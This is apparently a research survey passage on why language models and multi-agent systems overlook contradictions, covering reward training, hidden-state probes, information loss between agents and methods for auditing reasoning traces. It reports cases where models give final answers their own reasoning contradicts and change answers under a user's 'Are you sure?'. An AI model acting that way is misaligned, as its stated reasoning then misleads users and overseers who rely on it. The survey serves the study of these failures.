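| Kimi k1.5 | 1.00 |
| Doubao | 1.00 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.67 |
| o3-mini | 0.50 |

Three models adopted the false digit every time, and o3-mini never did. The test used only six word problems, so the ranking means little. In separate arithmetic problems, models generally resisted better when more digits were altered, perhaps because larger changes are easier to spot.

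Each model had first solved the problem correctly without the altered text, so inability to do the arithmetic does not fully explain the neglect. Deference may be part of the cause, because the prompt labelled the altered text as the model's own earlier work. Li and colleagues' conversations also suggest deference, since simply asking "Are you sure?" could lead a model to give an answer that did not match its reasoning trace. In both experiments, the conflict arose only with outside influence.

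Pointing out a contradiction does not guarantee that a model can resolve it. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, gave 13 models pairs of seemingly contradictory sentences and asked for an explanation that would make both true. For example, "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee everyday" are compatible if she buys it for her coworkers. The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded on 62.6 per cent of 195 pairs, as scored by a judge model. Most models could avoid contradicting the first sentence but had more trouble making the second one likely. Inventing a plausible background story is harder than redoing an addition, so these results probably understate how often models could repair a conflict like the one in the ferry trace.

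### What the training reward covers

Developers often train reasoning models on problems with known answers and reward them for getting the answer right. Under such a reward, a contradiction that leaves the answer correct costs the model nothing. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, describe a standard version of this training. Applied to the ferry question, where the traveller does catch the 11:05, it works as follows:

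1. The model writes eight responses, each with a trace and a final answer.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The program ignores the trace.
3. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If four of the eight answers are correct, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so correct responses score +1 and wrong ones −1.
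4. The algorithm adjusts the model to make the +1 responses more likely and the −1 responses less likely, traces included.

Suppose one of the four correct responses contains the two errors that cancelled out in the earlier example, a train that arrives ten minutes late and a walk that takes ten minutes less. That response scores +1, the same as a flawless trace, so the adjustment makes both contradictions more likely along with the answer. The original ferry trace scores −1 because its contradiction leads to the wrong answer. The reward therefore discourages contradictions only when they make the answer wrong.

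Jia and colleagues tested the effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text. During training, its accuracy on five sets of test questions rose from 51 to 54 per cent, but the share of responses whose trace did not support the answer also rose, from 6 per cent at step 60 to 19 per cent at step 140. In one example, the trace reaches −11 but the final answer is 10, which is correct and earns the full reward. When the team trained the same model on the same data but also rewarded better reasoning among the correct responses, the inconsistency did not rise. This is strong evidence that the original reward, and not simply the amount of training, caused the rise in this model.

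Only about 6 per cent of all responses were both inconsistent and correct by the end, so roughly two thirds of the 19 per cent that were inconsistent had wrong answers. A reward for correct answers would have given those responses nothing, so the lack of a penalty for harmless contradictions cannot directly explain them. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a model's trace correctly states that something "rings three times" but its answer is 2. A program that checks only answers would not detect the contradiction, but it would still mark the response wrong.

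Training may instead weaken the connection between the trace and the answer, so that they can diverge whether or not the answer is right. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured that connection in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They cut each trace short at successive points and recorded how likely the model was to still give its original answer. If the likelihood hardly changes, the trace has little influence on the answer. They also tested whether the trace is sufficient on its own, by checking whether a second model given the trace reaches the same answer with and without the question.

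After Qwen2.5-3B was trained with a reward for the answer only, the reasoning trace's influence on the answer had fallen on 19 of 40 tasks and its sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, influence ended below 0.1 (zero means no influence). Where both measures ended low, training the model to answer without written reasoning improved accuracy about as much as training it with reasoning. In such cases the answer is largely settled before the trace begins, so a contradiction in the trace is unlikely to change the answer, and the reward will not remove the contradiction.

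But influence did not fall on the other 21 tasks, and both measures rose reliably on tasks where training improved accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. This is probably because the model needed its written steps to solve those tasks, so errors in them would have reduced its rewards. However, Yu and colleagues did not count contradictions, and their main results come from a small model.

How easily a model can guess the right answer also matters. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that mismatches between correct answers and valid reasoning were extremely rare in mathematics, where a wrong method seldom produces the right number. They were frequent when models had to judge which of two responses was better, where a blind guess succeeds half the time. Questions with a few fixed options can also be answered correctly by luck. In *CLARity* (2025), after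 ordinary answer-only training, the reasoning trace was consistent with the answer in only 76.9 per cent of 1,236 correct responses. In some of the inconsistent ones, the model had ruled out every option and then chosen one of them. With a reward for consistency, the trace matched the answer in 96.5 per cent of correct responses.

Training for reasoning may make models answer defective questions, but this is less certain. Fan and colleagues suspect that it does, because rewards for accuracy and format do too little to limit the length of responses. They trained another model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas, and it then wrote more and abstained less. This shows that a model can learn the habit by imitation, but not that rewards created it.

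Comparisons between models give conflicting evidence about the effect of training for reasoning. Sadowski and Chudziak cite AbstentionBench, a test of 20 models, which found that such training reduced the ability to abstain by 24 per cent on average. Yet OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained on 55.7 per cent of Fan and colleagues' school problems with a missing number, compared with 46.9 per cent for GPT-4o. Reasoning models also did better than instruction-tuned ones on the contradictory logic puzzles. These models differ in much besides their rewards, so none of the comparisons isolates the effect of training.

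### Early answers, reflection and long inputs

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me check" after reaching an answer, but this reflection may give them little protection against contradictions. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first answer in each reasoning trace from eight models with the answers that followed. Usually, less than 2 per cent of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one, so the accuracy of the final answer depended mostly on the first.

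A low rate of correction is not itself a fault, because a model whose first answer is right has nothing to correct. But the models reflected more on easier problems and less on harder ones, where errors are more likely. Although Yang and colleagues found at least one moment of re-evaluation in 29 of the 30 failed traces they sampled, the model re-examined only its current line of reasoning and did not detect that it was solving an irrelevant problem. The word "wait" is therefore not evidence that a model has compared its claims with one another. For the same reason, prompts that tell a model to recheck may achieve little unless they specify what to compare.

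Early commitment to an answer would explain this pattern. A model that has settled on an answer could use later steps to defend it and treat a conflicting claim as unimportant. Yu and colleagues' truncation tests show that small models can settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. In Salimi and colleagues' cyberattack episodes, models usually kept their first suspect through several rounds of new evidence. Early commitment could explain this, but so could a failure to work out what the new evidence implied. No result here shows that commitment causes a model to pass over a contradiction.

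There is even less evidence about long inputs. Islam and colleagues planned to test models with the contradiction placed among as many as 128 irrelevant rules. But to save computing time, they stopped testing most models once accuracy fell below 95 per cent, which happened with a single irrelevant rule. They ran the full series only on the two larger instruction-tuned models, whose accuracy started at zero and so could not fall.

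The position of the contradiction also seemed to affect some models' accuracy, even in these short puzzles. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered correctly 55 per cent of the time when the contradictory statement came before the rules and 90 per cent when it came after them. Three other small reasoning models also did better when it came last. Two larger models did better when it came first, and position made little difference to a third larger model. These results are based on 20 puzzles per position and show no general bias towards recent text.

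### Do hidden states register the problem?

A network's hidden states are the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these numbers. If a probe could detect a contradiction that the text never mentions, the hidden states would contain information about it that the model does not use in its answer.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes to predict whether a trace would end in a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. They measured how often a probe gave a wrong trace a higher error score than a correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe reached 0.95 on complete traces and 0.79 on the first step alone. A classifier that used the words of the first step reached 0.59. The model's stated confidence hardly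 differed, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for correct ones.

The evidence suggests that hidden states help to predict failure, but it does not establish the team's stronger conclusion that models detect their own errors and conceal them. A probe may respond to the difficulty of the problem, which is present before the model makes any mistake. To allow for this, the team compared correct and wrong traces for the same problem. In Qwen2.5-3B, wrong traces received higher error scores on average (0.48 against 0.28), but only 18 problems had traces of both kinds. In the one model with reasoning training, a version of DeepSeek-R1, the same comparison on 14 problems found no significant difference. The text classifier relied on word frequencies, so a careful reader might find signs of trouble in the first step that the classifier missed.

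Attempts to use the signal to improve answers largely failed:

- Shifting the hidden states away from the direction associated with errors raised accuracy by at most four percentage points.
- Choosing the trace with the lowest error score worked about as well as choosing at random, and worse than a majority vote.
- Having the model retry lowered accuracy by three points. Retrying only when the first answer was known to be wrong raised it by one.
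- Replacing half of the hidden state with one from a correct trace reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B to zero.

Yuan and colleagues infer that the signal reflects the quality of the reasoning but does not control it. The last result only weakly supports this, because an intervention that destroys the output provides little evidence about what the signal normally does. The failed retries fit better with the other evidence, since both suggest that a warning of an error is not enough to repair it.

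These results don't test contradictions directly, because the probes learned to predict wrong answers, and a trace can be wrong without contradicting itself. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses a more suitable design. It holds difficulty constant by comparing hidden states for the same problem with and without an error planted in an earlier step. To test for contradictions, a researcher could plant a claim that conflicts with another step and check whether a probe can detect the conflict when the model's text does not mention it.

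## How do conflicting facts get lost between agents?

A multi-agent system can miss a contradiction because the aggregator never receives both sides of it. Suppose agent A's timetable lists a train's arrival as 10:45 and agent B's lists it as 10:55. Agent A reports the arrival time, but agent B reports only that the trains are running, because 10:55 doesn't look unusual on its own. The aggregator concludes, consistently with both reports, that a traveller on the train will catch the 11:05 ferry. Telling it to check more carefully would not help, because 10:55 appears in neither report.

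In this case the system has lost the contradiction, whereas an aggregator that received both times and ignored the difference would have neglected it. The final answer can look the same either way, so to tell loss from neglect, a researcher has to record what each agent read, what it passed on and what the aggregator received.

### Following both claims through a team

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, kept a record of conflicts that they had planted. They used 11 tasks from Harvey LAB, a collection of legal work in which agents review company documents and write a report on the warning signs. The team changed recurring figures in some folders but not in others, which produced 73 numerical conflicts, five to seven per task. The agents received the ordinary instructions, with no hint that anyone had altered the documents.

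The team compared three arrangements:

- With no delegation, one agent reads the documents and writes the report.
- With optional delegation, a lead agent may read documents itself, create workers and give them overlapping material.
- With required delegation, each worker reads an assigned part of the documents, and the lead works only from what the workers pass on.

GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each ran every task twice under each arrangement, with the same spending limit, so each arrangement had 438 chances to catch a conflict.

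The team's main measure is pair recall, the share of conflicts for which both claims are present at a given stage:

R(t) = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[Gᵢ ⊆ Eᵢ(t)]

Here N is the number of cases, Gᵢ is the pair of conflicting figures in case i, and Eᵢ(t) contains whichever of those figures appeared at stage t. The bracket equals 1 if both figures appeared, even if they came from different agents, and 0 otherwise. If the workers together read both figures for three of four conflicts but report both for only one, pair recall falls from 75 to 25 per cent.

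Pair recall measures only whether the figures are present. A judge model separately read each final report and counted a conflict as detected if the report identified the discrepancy and compared the figures accurately.

| Stage | No delegation | Optional | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both claims | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Workers reported both claims | – | 12.8% | 24.4% |
| Both claims reached the lead | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
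| Final report contained both claims | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| Final report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

When delegation was required, the agents read more but detected fewer conflicts. The workers collectively read both claims in 301 cases but reported both in only 106 of them, and this drop occurred in all three models. The fall in detection is less certain, because the total only fell from 71 conflicts to 58, and Claude Haiku 5.5's detection rate rose slightly, from 15.8 to 17.8 per cent. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of delegation, because the required arrangement divided up the documents and kept the lead agent away from them.

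Optional delegation gave the best detection rate for every model, but not always because of the workers. The two GPT models created workers in fewer than half of their runs, and for each model, those workers reported both sides of a conflict in only one of 146 cases. Claude Haiku 5.5 always created workers. Working alone, it read both claims for 21.2 per cent of conflicts and detected 15.8 per cent. With optional delegation, those rates rose to 56.2 and 30.1 per cent. Claude Haiku 5.5 accounted for 21 of the 35 additional conflicts that the three models caught.

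### One worker or two

Zhang and colleagues then divided the 301 cases by who had read the claims, and checked how the single agent had done on the same conflicts.

| Who read the claims under required delegation | Cases | Detected with required delegation | Detected by the single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker read both | 111 | 34.2% | 22.5% |
| Different workers read one each | 190 | 10.0% | 18.9% |

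The comparison favours the teams because it includes only cases in which the workers had read both claims, whether or not the single agent had. This may explain some of the teams' advantage in the top row. It also makes the bottom row stronger evidence, because the teams did worse there even though the choice of cases favoured them.

When different workers had read two conflicting claims, they omitted at least one of them in 73.2 per cent of cases, compared with 50.5 per cent when one worker had read both. A worker that has seen only one of two conflicting revenue figures has little reason to think that it matters. But the agents chose what to read, so the two groups of conflicts may also differ in other ways. A stronger test would give agents the same evidence and vary only which agent receives which part.

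### Separating loss from neglect

A single agent has no handoff in which to lose a claim, yet it read both claims in 50.2 per cent of cases and flagged the conflict in only 16.2 per cent. This suggests that it caught about a third of the conflicts it had read in full. The same calculation is possible for required delegation after converting the published rates into counts.

| Outcome | No delegation | Required delegation |
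|---|---|---|
| The lead lacked a claim because the agents had not read both | 218 | 136 |
| The agents read both, but the lead did not receive both | 0 | 195 |
| The lead had both but did not flag the conflict | 149 | 49 |
| The report flagged the conflict | 71 | 58 |

With no delegation, the "lead" is the single agent, and its column assumes it had read both claims for every conflict it flagged. On these figures, neglect explains more of the single agent's failures than of the team lead's. The team's largest problem is that conflicting facts get lost between agents.

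Some of the 195 losses may be due to neglect by a worker, since in 56 of them one worker had read both figures but did not report both. The lead also neglected conflicts. When one worker supplied both claims, the reports flagged 52 of 72 conflicts, but when the claims came from different contributors, they flagged only 6 of 35. In the 72 cases, the worker may already have pointed out the discrepancy, so the lead only had to repeat it.

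The two-thirds estimate for the single agent is rough and describes none of the three models well. GPT-5.6 Luna read both claims in 69.9 per cent of cases and flagged the conflict in 15.8 per cent, so it caught fewer than a quarter of the conflicts it had read in full. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged the same share but read both claims in only 21.2 per cent of cases, so it caught about three quarters.

"Read both" also means only that both figures appeared at some point during the run. An agent may have seen them hours of work apart, and the earlier one may no longer have been in its working text when the later one arrived. The scoring of detection is also imperfect. A report that mentions a discrepancy but compares the figures wrongly counts as a miss, and the team found three passes in which the judge had credited a neighbouring comparison instead of the planted one. An agent could also have noticed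 a conflict in its trace but left it out of the report, which would be a failure to report rather than to notice.

When the single agent's final report contained both conflicting figures, it usually flagged the conflict (71 of 80 cases). In most of the cases where the conflict went unflagged, the report omitted at least one of the figures, so a reader could not have compared them.

### Why handoffs drop what matters later

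A summary can contain only what its writer thought worth passing on. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with 56 small text games whose rules the player had to discover. One agent played eight times and kept its full history. In a chain of eight agents, each played once and left the next a note of at most 300 characters. By the end, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after playing four times.

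A chain of agents that passed on the complete record did as well as the single agent, so changing the agent did not cause the loss. The length limit explained only part of it. When each writer could consult the record of all earlier games, notes of the same length recovered 70 to 82 per cent of the loss in the games where it was largest, which suggests that most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries. Instructions to record evidence or keep a ledger of open questions made little difference. Liu studied hidden rules, not contradictions, but the same risk applies to a figure that matters only when compared with another.

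Facts can also get lost on the way from the lead agent to a worker. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test in which models build AI agents, identifies failures in which the lead had a detail but never passed it on. It counts these separately from failures in which the lead never obtained the detail, or passed it on and the worker still got it wrong. The lead failed to pass on a detail it had in 29 of 292 builds. This is a minimum, since details that the lead sent too late count as the worker's errors.

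Agents that divide the reading among themselves can still find conflicts. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), detection of contradictions planted in software documentation rose from 10.6 per cent with one agent to 57.5 per cent with eight that shared a searchable store of findings.

### Facts that nobody mentions

Agents can also lose evidence in open discussion, before anyone writes a summary. Psychologists have studied this in humans since the 1980s with "hidden profile" tasks. Every member of a group receives the same facts favouring a wrong option. Each also receives private facts that point to the right option when combined, but nobody is told which facts are private.

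*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. All four are told that a bridge leads to West City. One is also told that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. The two private facts rule out the bridge only when combined. This is like the contradictions among three or more claims described earlier, except that the claims start with different agents.

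Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7 per cent of the time. For most tasks, the researchers required that GPT-4.1 usually succeed with all the facts and usually fail with only one agent's share. This selection guarantees a gap before discussion, but discussion could still have closed it. On three of the tasks, human groups also did worse than people with all the facts, scoring 38.5 per cent compared with 60.4 per cent.

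To test whether the agents were failing to share facts or to combine them, the team made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding an agent that summarised the discussion after each round raised accuracy only to 24.1 and 71.3 per cent respectively, because a summary cannot include facts that no agent has stated. Most of the failure therefore occurred when agents did not share facts, before they could see a contradiction to neglect.

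Results from a newer model fit the same account. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, ran HiddenBench discussions with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and found that agents stated only 1.7 per cent of the private facts in full. When the model decided from the complete transcript, it was right 25.6 per cent of the time, compared with 35.9 per cent with no notes and 89.7 per cent when given every fact. The 1.7 per cent is probably too low, because the team searched for matching text and would have missed paraphrases. The prompt asked agents to keep each message to one or two sentences, which left little room for evidence.

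Better-organised discussion recovers much of the loss. Li, Naito and Shirado had each agent share one or two facts and give a reason against the leading option for two rounds before deciding. With this format, GPT-4.1 reached 80 per cent on the 18 tasks. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) used a controller to choose which agent spoke next and whether it should, for example, challenge the group or supply a new fact. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 43.1 per cent after ordinary discussion and 95.4 per cent with all the facts. It solved every task under the best controllers.

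Agents can fail even after they have shared their information. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided the data for 30 computing problems among 2 to 100 agents and used the logs to classify the failures. In 28.6 per cent of the runs they analysed, agents had received all the data and still computed a wrong answer. In 29.9 per cent, agents submitted different answers to the same problem. One group of 100 agents gave 12 different values for the same checksum and never resolved the contradiction. The team concludes that the main difficulty is combining information, but the most frequent failure, at 37.2 per cent, was submitting an answer before collecting enough of it.

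Even a decision-maker that has every fact may give more weight to facts that more agents repeat. Imel and colleagues gave models complete lists of facts, labeled with who had stated each one. In tasks where every agent held the misleading facts and only one agent held each useful fact, removing the labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points. The researchers had assigned the shared facts to every agent, so repetition added no evidence. Similarly, an aggregator that receives a time of 10:55 from three agents and 10:45 from one might prefer 10:55, even though all three read the same outdated timetable.

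## How is reasoning text checked for contradictions?

A full audit of a reasoning trace has five stages. The auditor:

1. splits the text into steps;
2. extracts the claims in each step, with their scope and time;
3. looks for claims that cannot all be true;
4. checks whether the text later corrects or explains each conflict;
5. decides whether the conclusion depends on a disputed claim.

Most published systems cover only some of these stages. An invented example shows why each one matters. A school secretary asks a model whether £500 will pay for a museum trip in June, and attaches the price lists. The model writes:

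1. The group consists of 24 pupils and 3 teachers.
2. In summer the museum charges £6 per pupil and lets teachers in free.
3. Tickets therefore cost 24 × £6 = £134.
4. No, 24 × 6 is 144, so tickets cost £144.
5. In winter the museum charges only £4 per pupil, but the trip is in June.
6. One coach seats 30 people and costs £310 for the day.
7. Lunches cost £3 per pupil, or £72, and both teachers will bring their own.
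8. Tickets at £144, the coach at £280 and lunches at £72 come to £496, so £500 is enough.

### From steps to a verdict

These steps are already numbered, but a real trace is continuous text, and auditors divide it in different ways. Most start a new step at every blank line. *Reasoning Jury* points out that this can cut a calculation in half, and splits only at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence. *LCoT-GV* (Jaulmes and Alam, 2026) starts a new step at words such as "So", "Actually" and "Wait". *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) treats every sentence as a step. A language model could also insert the breaks, but it may put them in different places each time or alter the text.

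How the auditor divides a trace into steps affects the failure rate. In the museum trace, steps 1 and 6 each conflict with a later step, so two of eight steps fail. If the auditor had merged steps 3 and 4, two of seven would fail, although the reasoning would be the same.

An auditor also needs the full trace, because a summary might well omit a detail such as the £310 in the museum trace. According to Chen and colleagues, in March 2026 OpenAI and Google gave developers only summaries of their models' reasoning, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral supplied the full text.

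Many steps contain nothing to check. In 13 traces that Chen and colleagues split into 2,030 sentences, only 1,171 made a checkable claim. The rest were remarks such as "Let us consider this approach". From the sentences that remain, the auditor has to extract each claim together with any words that limit it. In the museum trace, four subjects have more than one value:

| Subject | Values | Same scope and time? | Corrected later? | Does the answer depend on it? |
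|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket price | £6 (step 2), £4 (step 5) | No, summer and winter | – | – |
| Ticket total | £134 (step 3), £144 (step 4) | Yes | Yes, in step 4 | – |
| Number of teachers | 3 (step 1), 2 (step 7) | Yes | No | No |
| Coach | £310 (step 6), £280 (step 8) | Yes | No | Yes |

The two ticket prices conflict only if the auditor drops the words "in summer" and "in winter". The two ticket totals do conflict, but step 4 openly corrects step 3, so the auditor should not flag them. It should still check that the model later uses the corrected figure, as step 8 does. If step 8 had used £134, the trace would contain a new contradiction.

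Salimi and colleagues' judge model also leaves explicit corrections unmarked. For the museum trace, its output should be 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, which marks steps 1 and 6. The list omits the later steps involved, so a reader would have to find steps 7 and 8 again. Chen and colleagues' annotators, by contrast, marked mistakes even when the model later fixed them, so they would have marked step 3.

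The auditor can test whether the answer depends on a disputed claim by using Rescher and Manor's technique and trying each value in turn. The trip costs £496 if the coach is £280, which the money covers, but £526 if the coach is £310, which it doesn't. A third teacher would fit on the coach and add at most a £3 lunch, so that conflict doesn't change either result. The trace therefore has two unresolved contradictions, but only the one about the coach price undermines its conclusion.

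### Having a model read the whole trace

A judge model that receives the whole trace can use context. It needs no special rule to work out that "both teachers" means two.

The main test of this approach in *Reasoning Jury* uses 200 solutions to advanced competition mathematics problems, with the faulty steps marked by people. Claude Opus 4.6 found 62.5 per cent of those steps, at about 40 cents per solution, and 81.7 per cent of the steps it flagged were faulty. A panel of three copies of gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights, judged each solution separately and then debated it, for about 6 cents per solution. On a score that balances faulty steps caught against sound steps left alone, the panel reached 82.3 and Opus 73.7. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 on its own, so a strong single judge can do as well as a panel.

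When a majority of judges had to flag the same step, the panels caught only 38 to 63 per cent of the faulty steps, because the judges seldom agreed on which step to flag. Pooling all the steps that any judge flagged recovered most of the benefit of a panel.

These scores cover faults of every kind, so they may not hold for contradictions alone. They were also much lower on 1,226 traces about science, coding and general reasoning, where the same panel scored 61.5 and Opus 58.4.

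### Comparing claims in pairs

A method that needs less computation uses a small classifier that reads two passages and estimates how likely the first is to entail the second, contradict it or do neither. *StepGap* (2026) reports a contradiction when the probability of contradiction reaches 0.5, while Jaulmes and Alam require 0.7. Different versions of these classifiers list the scores in different orders, so a program that assumed the wrong order could report agreement as contradiction. To avoid this, *StepGap* first enters "A cat is an animal" as both passages and takes the highest score to be the one for entailment.

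A trace with n claims has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare, so 40 claims make 780 pairs and 400 claims make 79,800. Jaulmes and Alam therefore compare each new step only with the last 30 steps in the current line of reasoning, older steps in that line that led to more than one continuation, and steps from which nothing has yet followed. A claim from 50 steps back that led to just one further step would not be compared with the new one. Building the links took up to three minutes per trace on one graphics processor.

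It is unclear how well this method finds contradictions, because Jaulmes and Alam did not check whether the linked steps really conflicted. They used the links to predict whether a trace would end in a correct answer. Removing the contradiction links lowered the accuracy of these predictions by only 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on which model wrote the traces. On competition mathematics, a classifier that used only trace length made better predictions than their method for both models on which they compared the two.

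### Contradictions that no pair contains

Comparing pairs cannot find every contradiction, even with a perfect classifier. Let A, B and C be the ages of Anna, Ben and Carla from the earlier example, in which each is older than the next and Carla is older than Anna:

- A > B and B > C are both true if the ages are 30, 20 and 10.
- B > C and C > A are both true if the ages are 10, 30 and 20.
- C > A and A > B are both true if the ages are 20, 10 and 30.

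No pair is contradictory, but A > B and B > C together imply A > C, which rules out C > A.

A solver can find this conflict. Solvers such as Z3 are programs that search for values satisfying a list of constraints, or prove that none exist. In the standard input language, the three claims become:

```
(set-option :produce-unsat-cores true)
(declare-const A Real)
(declare-const B Real)
(declare-const C Real)
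(assert (! (> A B) :named claim1))
(assert (! (> B C) :named claim2))
(assert (! (> C A) :named claim3))
(check-sat)
(get-unsat-core)
```

The solver returns "unsat", meaning that no three ages satisfy all the claims. The last line retrieves the claims that cause the contradiction, in this case all three.

He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, prove by construction that arbitrarily large sets of claims can be inconsistent even when every pair is consistent. They also construct inconsistent chains of claims, of any length, that become consistent when any single claim is removed, so an auditor who leaves out even one claim will find no contradiction.

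Testing every possible group is not practical, since 40 claims already make 9,880 groups of three. Asking a model about all the claims at once avoids this, but He and colleagues argue that its judgement becomes less reliable as the set grows. Their method instead uses the model's answers to narrow down the conflict:

1. Ask a model whether the whole set is consistent. If not, split it in half.
2. If one half is inconsistent on its own, continue with that half.
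3. If both halves are consistent, the conflict needs claims from each. Keep one half fixed and shrink the other until every remaining claim is necessary, then shrink the half that was fixed.

With a perfect judge, the number of questions grows in proportion to k log n, where k is the number of conflicting claims and n is the total number of claims. For three conflicting claims among 40, k log₂ n is about 16. A real judge makes mistakes, and an early wrong answer can send the search to the wrong half of the claims.

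### Turning steps into logic

A solver can only check formulas, so *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate the trace into formulas, one step at a time. The solver Z3 then compares each new formula with those already accepted. VeriCoT records a contradiction if the accepted formulas rule out the new one, and accepts the new one if they imply it. Otherwise, the model looks for a missing premise in the source text or in common sense, and if none is enough to support the step, VeriCoT marks it "ungrounded". In the museum trace, step 6 gives the formula coach = 310 and step 8 gives coach = 280, which Z3 would find inconsistent with step 6.

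VeriCoT leaves a step out of the accepted formulas if it contradicts them, so the earlier claim always stands, even when the later step corrects a mistake. If a trace contains "The coach costs £310" and then "No, that was last year's price; it costs £280", VeriCoT cannot withdraw the first price and would flag the correction.

*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs the solver while the model is still writing. It divides each step into facts, unstated assumptions (such as "a father is a parent") and a conclusion. The solver then checks whether the facts and assumptions could be true while the conclusion is false. If that is impossible, the conclusion follows. Because of the explosion described earlier, this test alone would approve any conclusion drawn from contradictory facts, so *LogicTrack* also checks that the facts and assumptions can all be true together. An audit at this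 stage cannot account for later corrections, so it would reject step 3 of the museum trace before the model could write step 4.

Steps often fail verification without contradicting anything. The solver may refute a step, fail to decide it, or receive a formula with faulty syntax, and only refutation shows a contradiction. In ordinary traces from seven models, between 11 and 76 per cent of steps went unverified, depending on the model and the dataset, excluding one combination in which the model wrote no steps. The 76 per cent came from Gemini 2.5 on science questions, 86 per cent of which it answered correctly.

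Feng and colleagues' results also show that failing the audit can mean little. Their traces came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Questions | Traces that passed | Correct answers among traces that passed | Correct answers among traces that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

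The last column is calculated from the published rates. On the logic puzzles, traces that failed the audit were more likely to be wrong, but on the tax questions they were right almost as often as the average trace (80 per cent). Most audit failures were due to ungrounded steps, not contradictions.

### How translation goes wrong

A solver's proof applies to the formulas, which may not match the original sentences. In the museum trace, if the translator calls the coach price "coach_cost" in step 6 and "transport" in step 8, the solver treats them as separate quantities and misses the conflict. If the translator writes "ticket_price = 6" and "ticket_price = 4" without the seasons, the solver reports a contradiction that the trace doesn't contain.

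A formula can also be weaker than the sentence it stands for. In an example from *VeriCoT*, Charlie was born in 2005, and the system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. Z3 can then derive that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. If the trace had claimed "at most 15" instead, Z3 would find the step unsupported but not contradictory, because someone who is at most 15 is also at most 18, so both formulas can be true. *VeriCoT* incorrectly states that the premise would contradict this claim. To find a contradiction, Z3 would also need a lower limit, such as a premise that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023.

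Feng and colleagues acknowledge that, although their method can prove that the formulas follow from the premises, it cannot guarantee that the original sentences or the premises are correct.

### Tracking what each step depends on

A reasoning step can look reasonable on its own and still conflict with an assumption made much earlier. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks such assumptions by turning a reasoning trace into a tree. A language model labels each step as one of seven operations, such as deriving a result, assuming a case or rejecting one. It then rewrites the step's content in a fixed vocabulary, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" become the same claim. A program that uses no language model attaches each step to the earlier result it depends on and tests it against everything established along that branch.

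In one logic puzzle, the model Qwen3-8B split its reasoning into two cases at step 66. Step 90 contradicted the assumption of the first case, and the model correctly rejected that case at step 112. ARBOR flagged step 90. A process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps, missed step 90 and flagged step 112 instead.

Four researchers reviewed samples of the flagged steps. ARBOR's closest category to contradiction is "unsupported deduction", which covers results, answers and checks that conflict with what the model had established or with the rules of the task. In this category, the reviewers confirmed 78 per cent of ARBOR's flags but only 9 per cent of the process reward model's. This gap probably overstates ARBOR's advantage, because Li and colleagues made the reward model flag about as much text as ARBOR did, and it might have been right more often with a stricter threshold.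 ARBOR also flagged 80 per cent of the 44 errors that the reviewers confirmed, but this figure excludes errors that every method missed, because the reviewers saw only flagged steps.

The tree also shows which steps the final answer depends on. Li and colleagues looked at derivations that the established results did not permit:

| Task | Errors that the answer depended on | Wrong answers that depended on such an error | Correct answers that depended on such an error |
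|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 6% | 35% | 15% |
| Arithmetic puzzles (24 Game) | 14% | 65% | 1% |
| Planning (PlanBench) | 9% | 79% | 13% |

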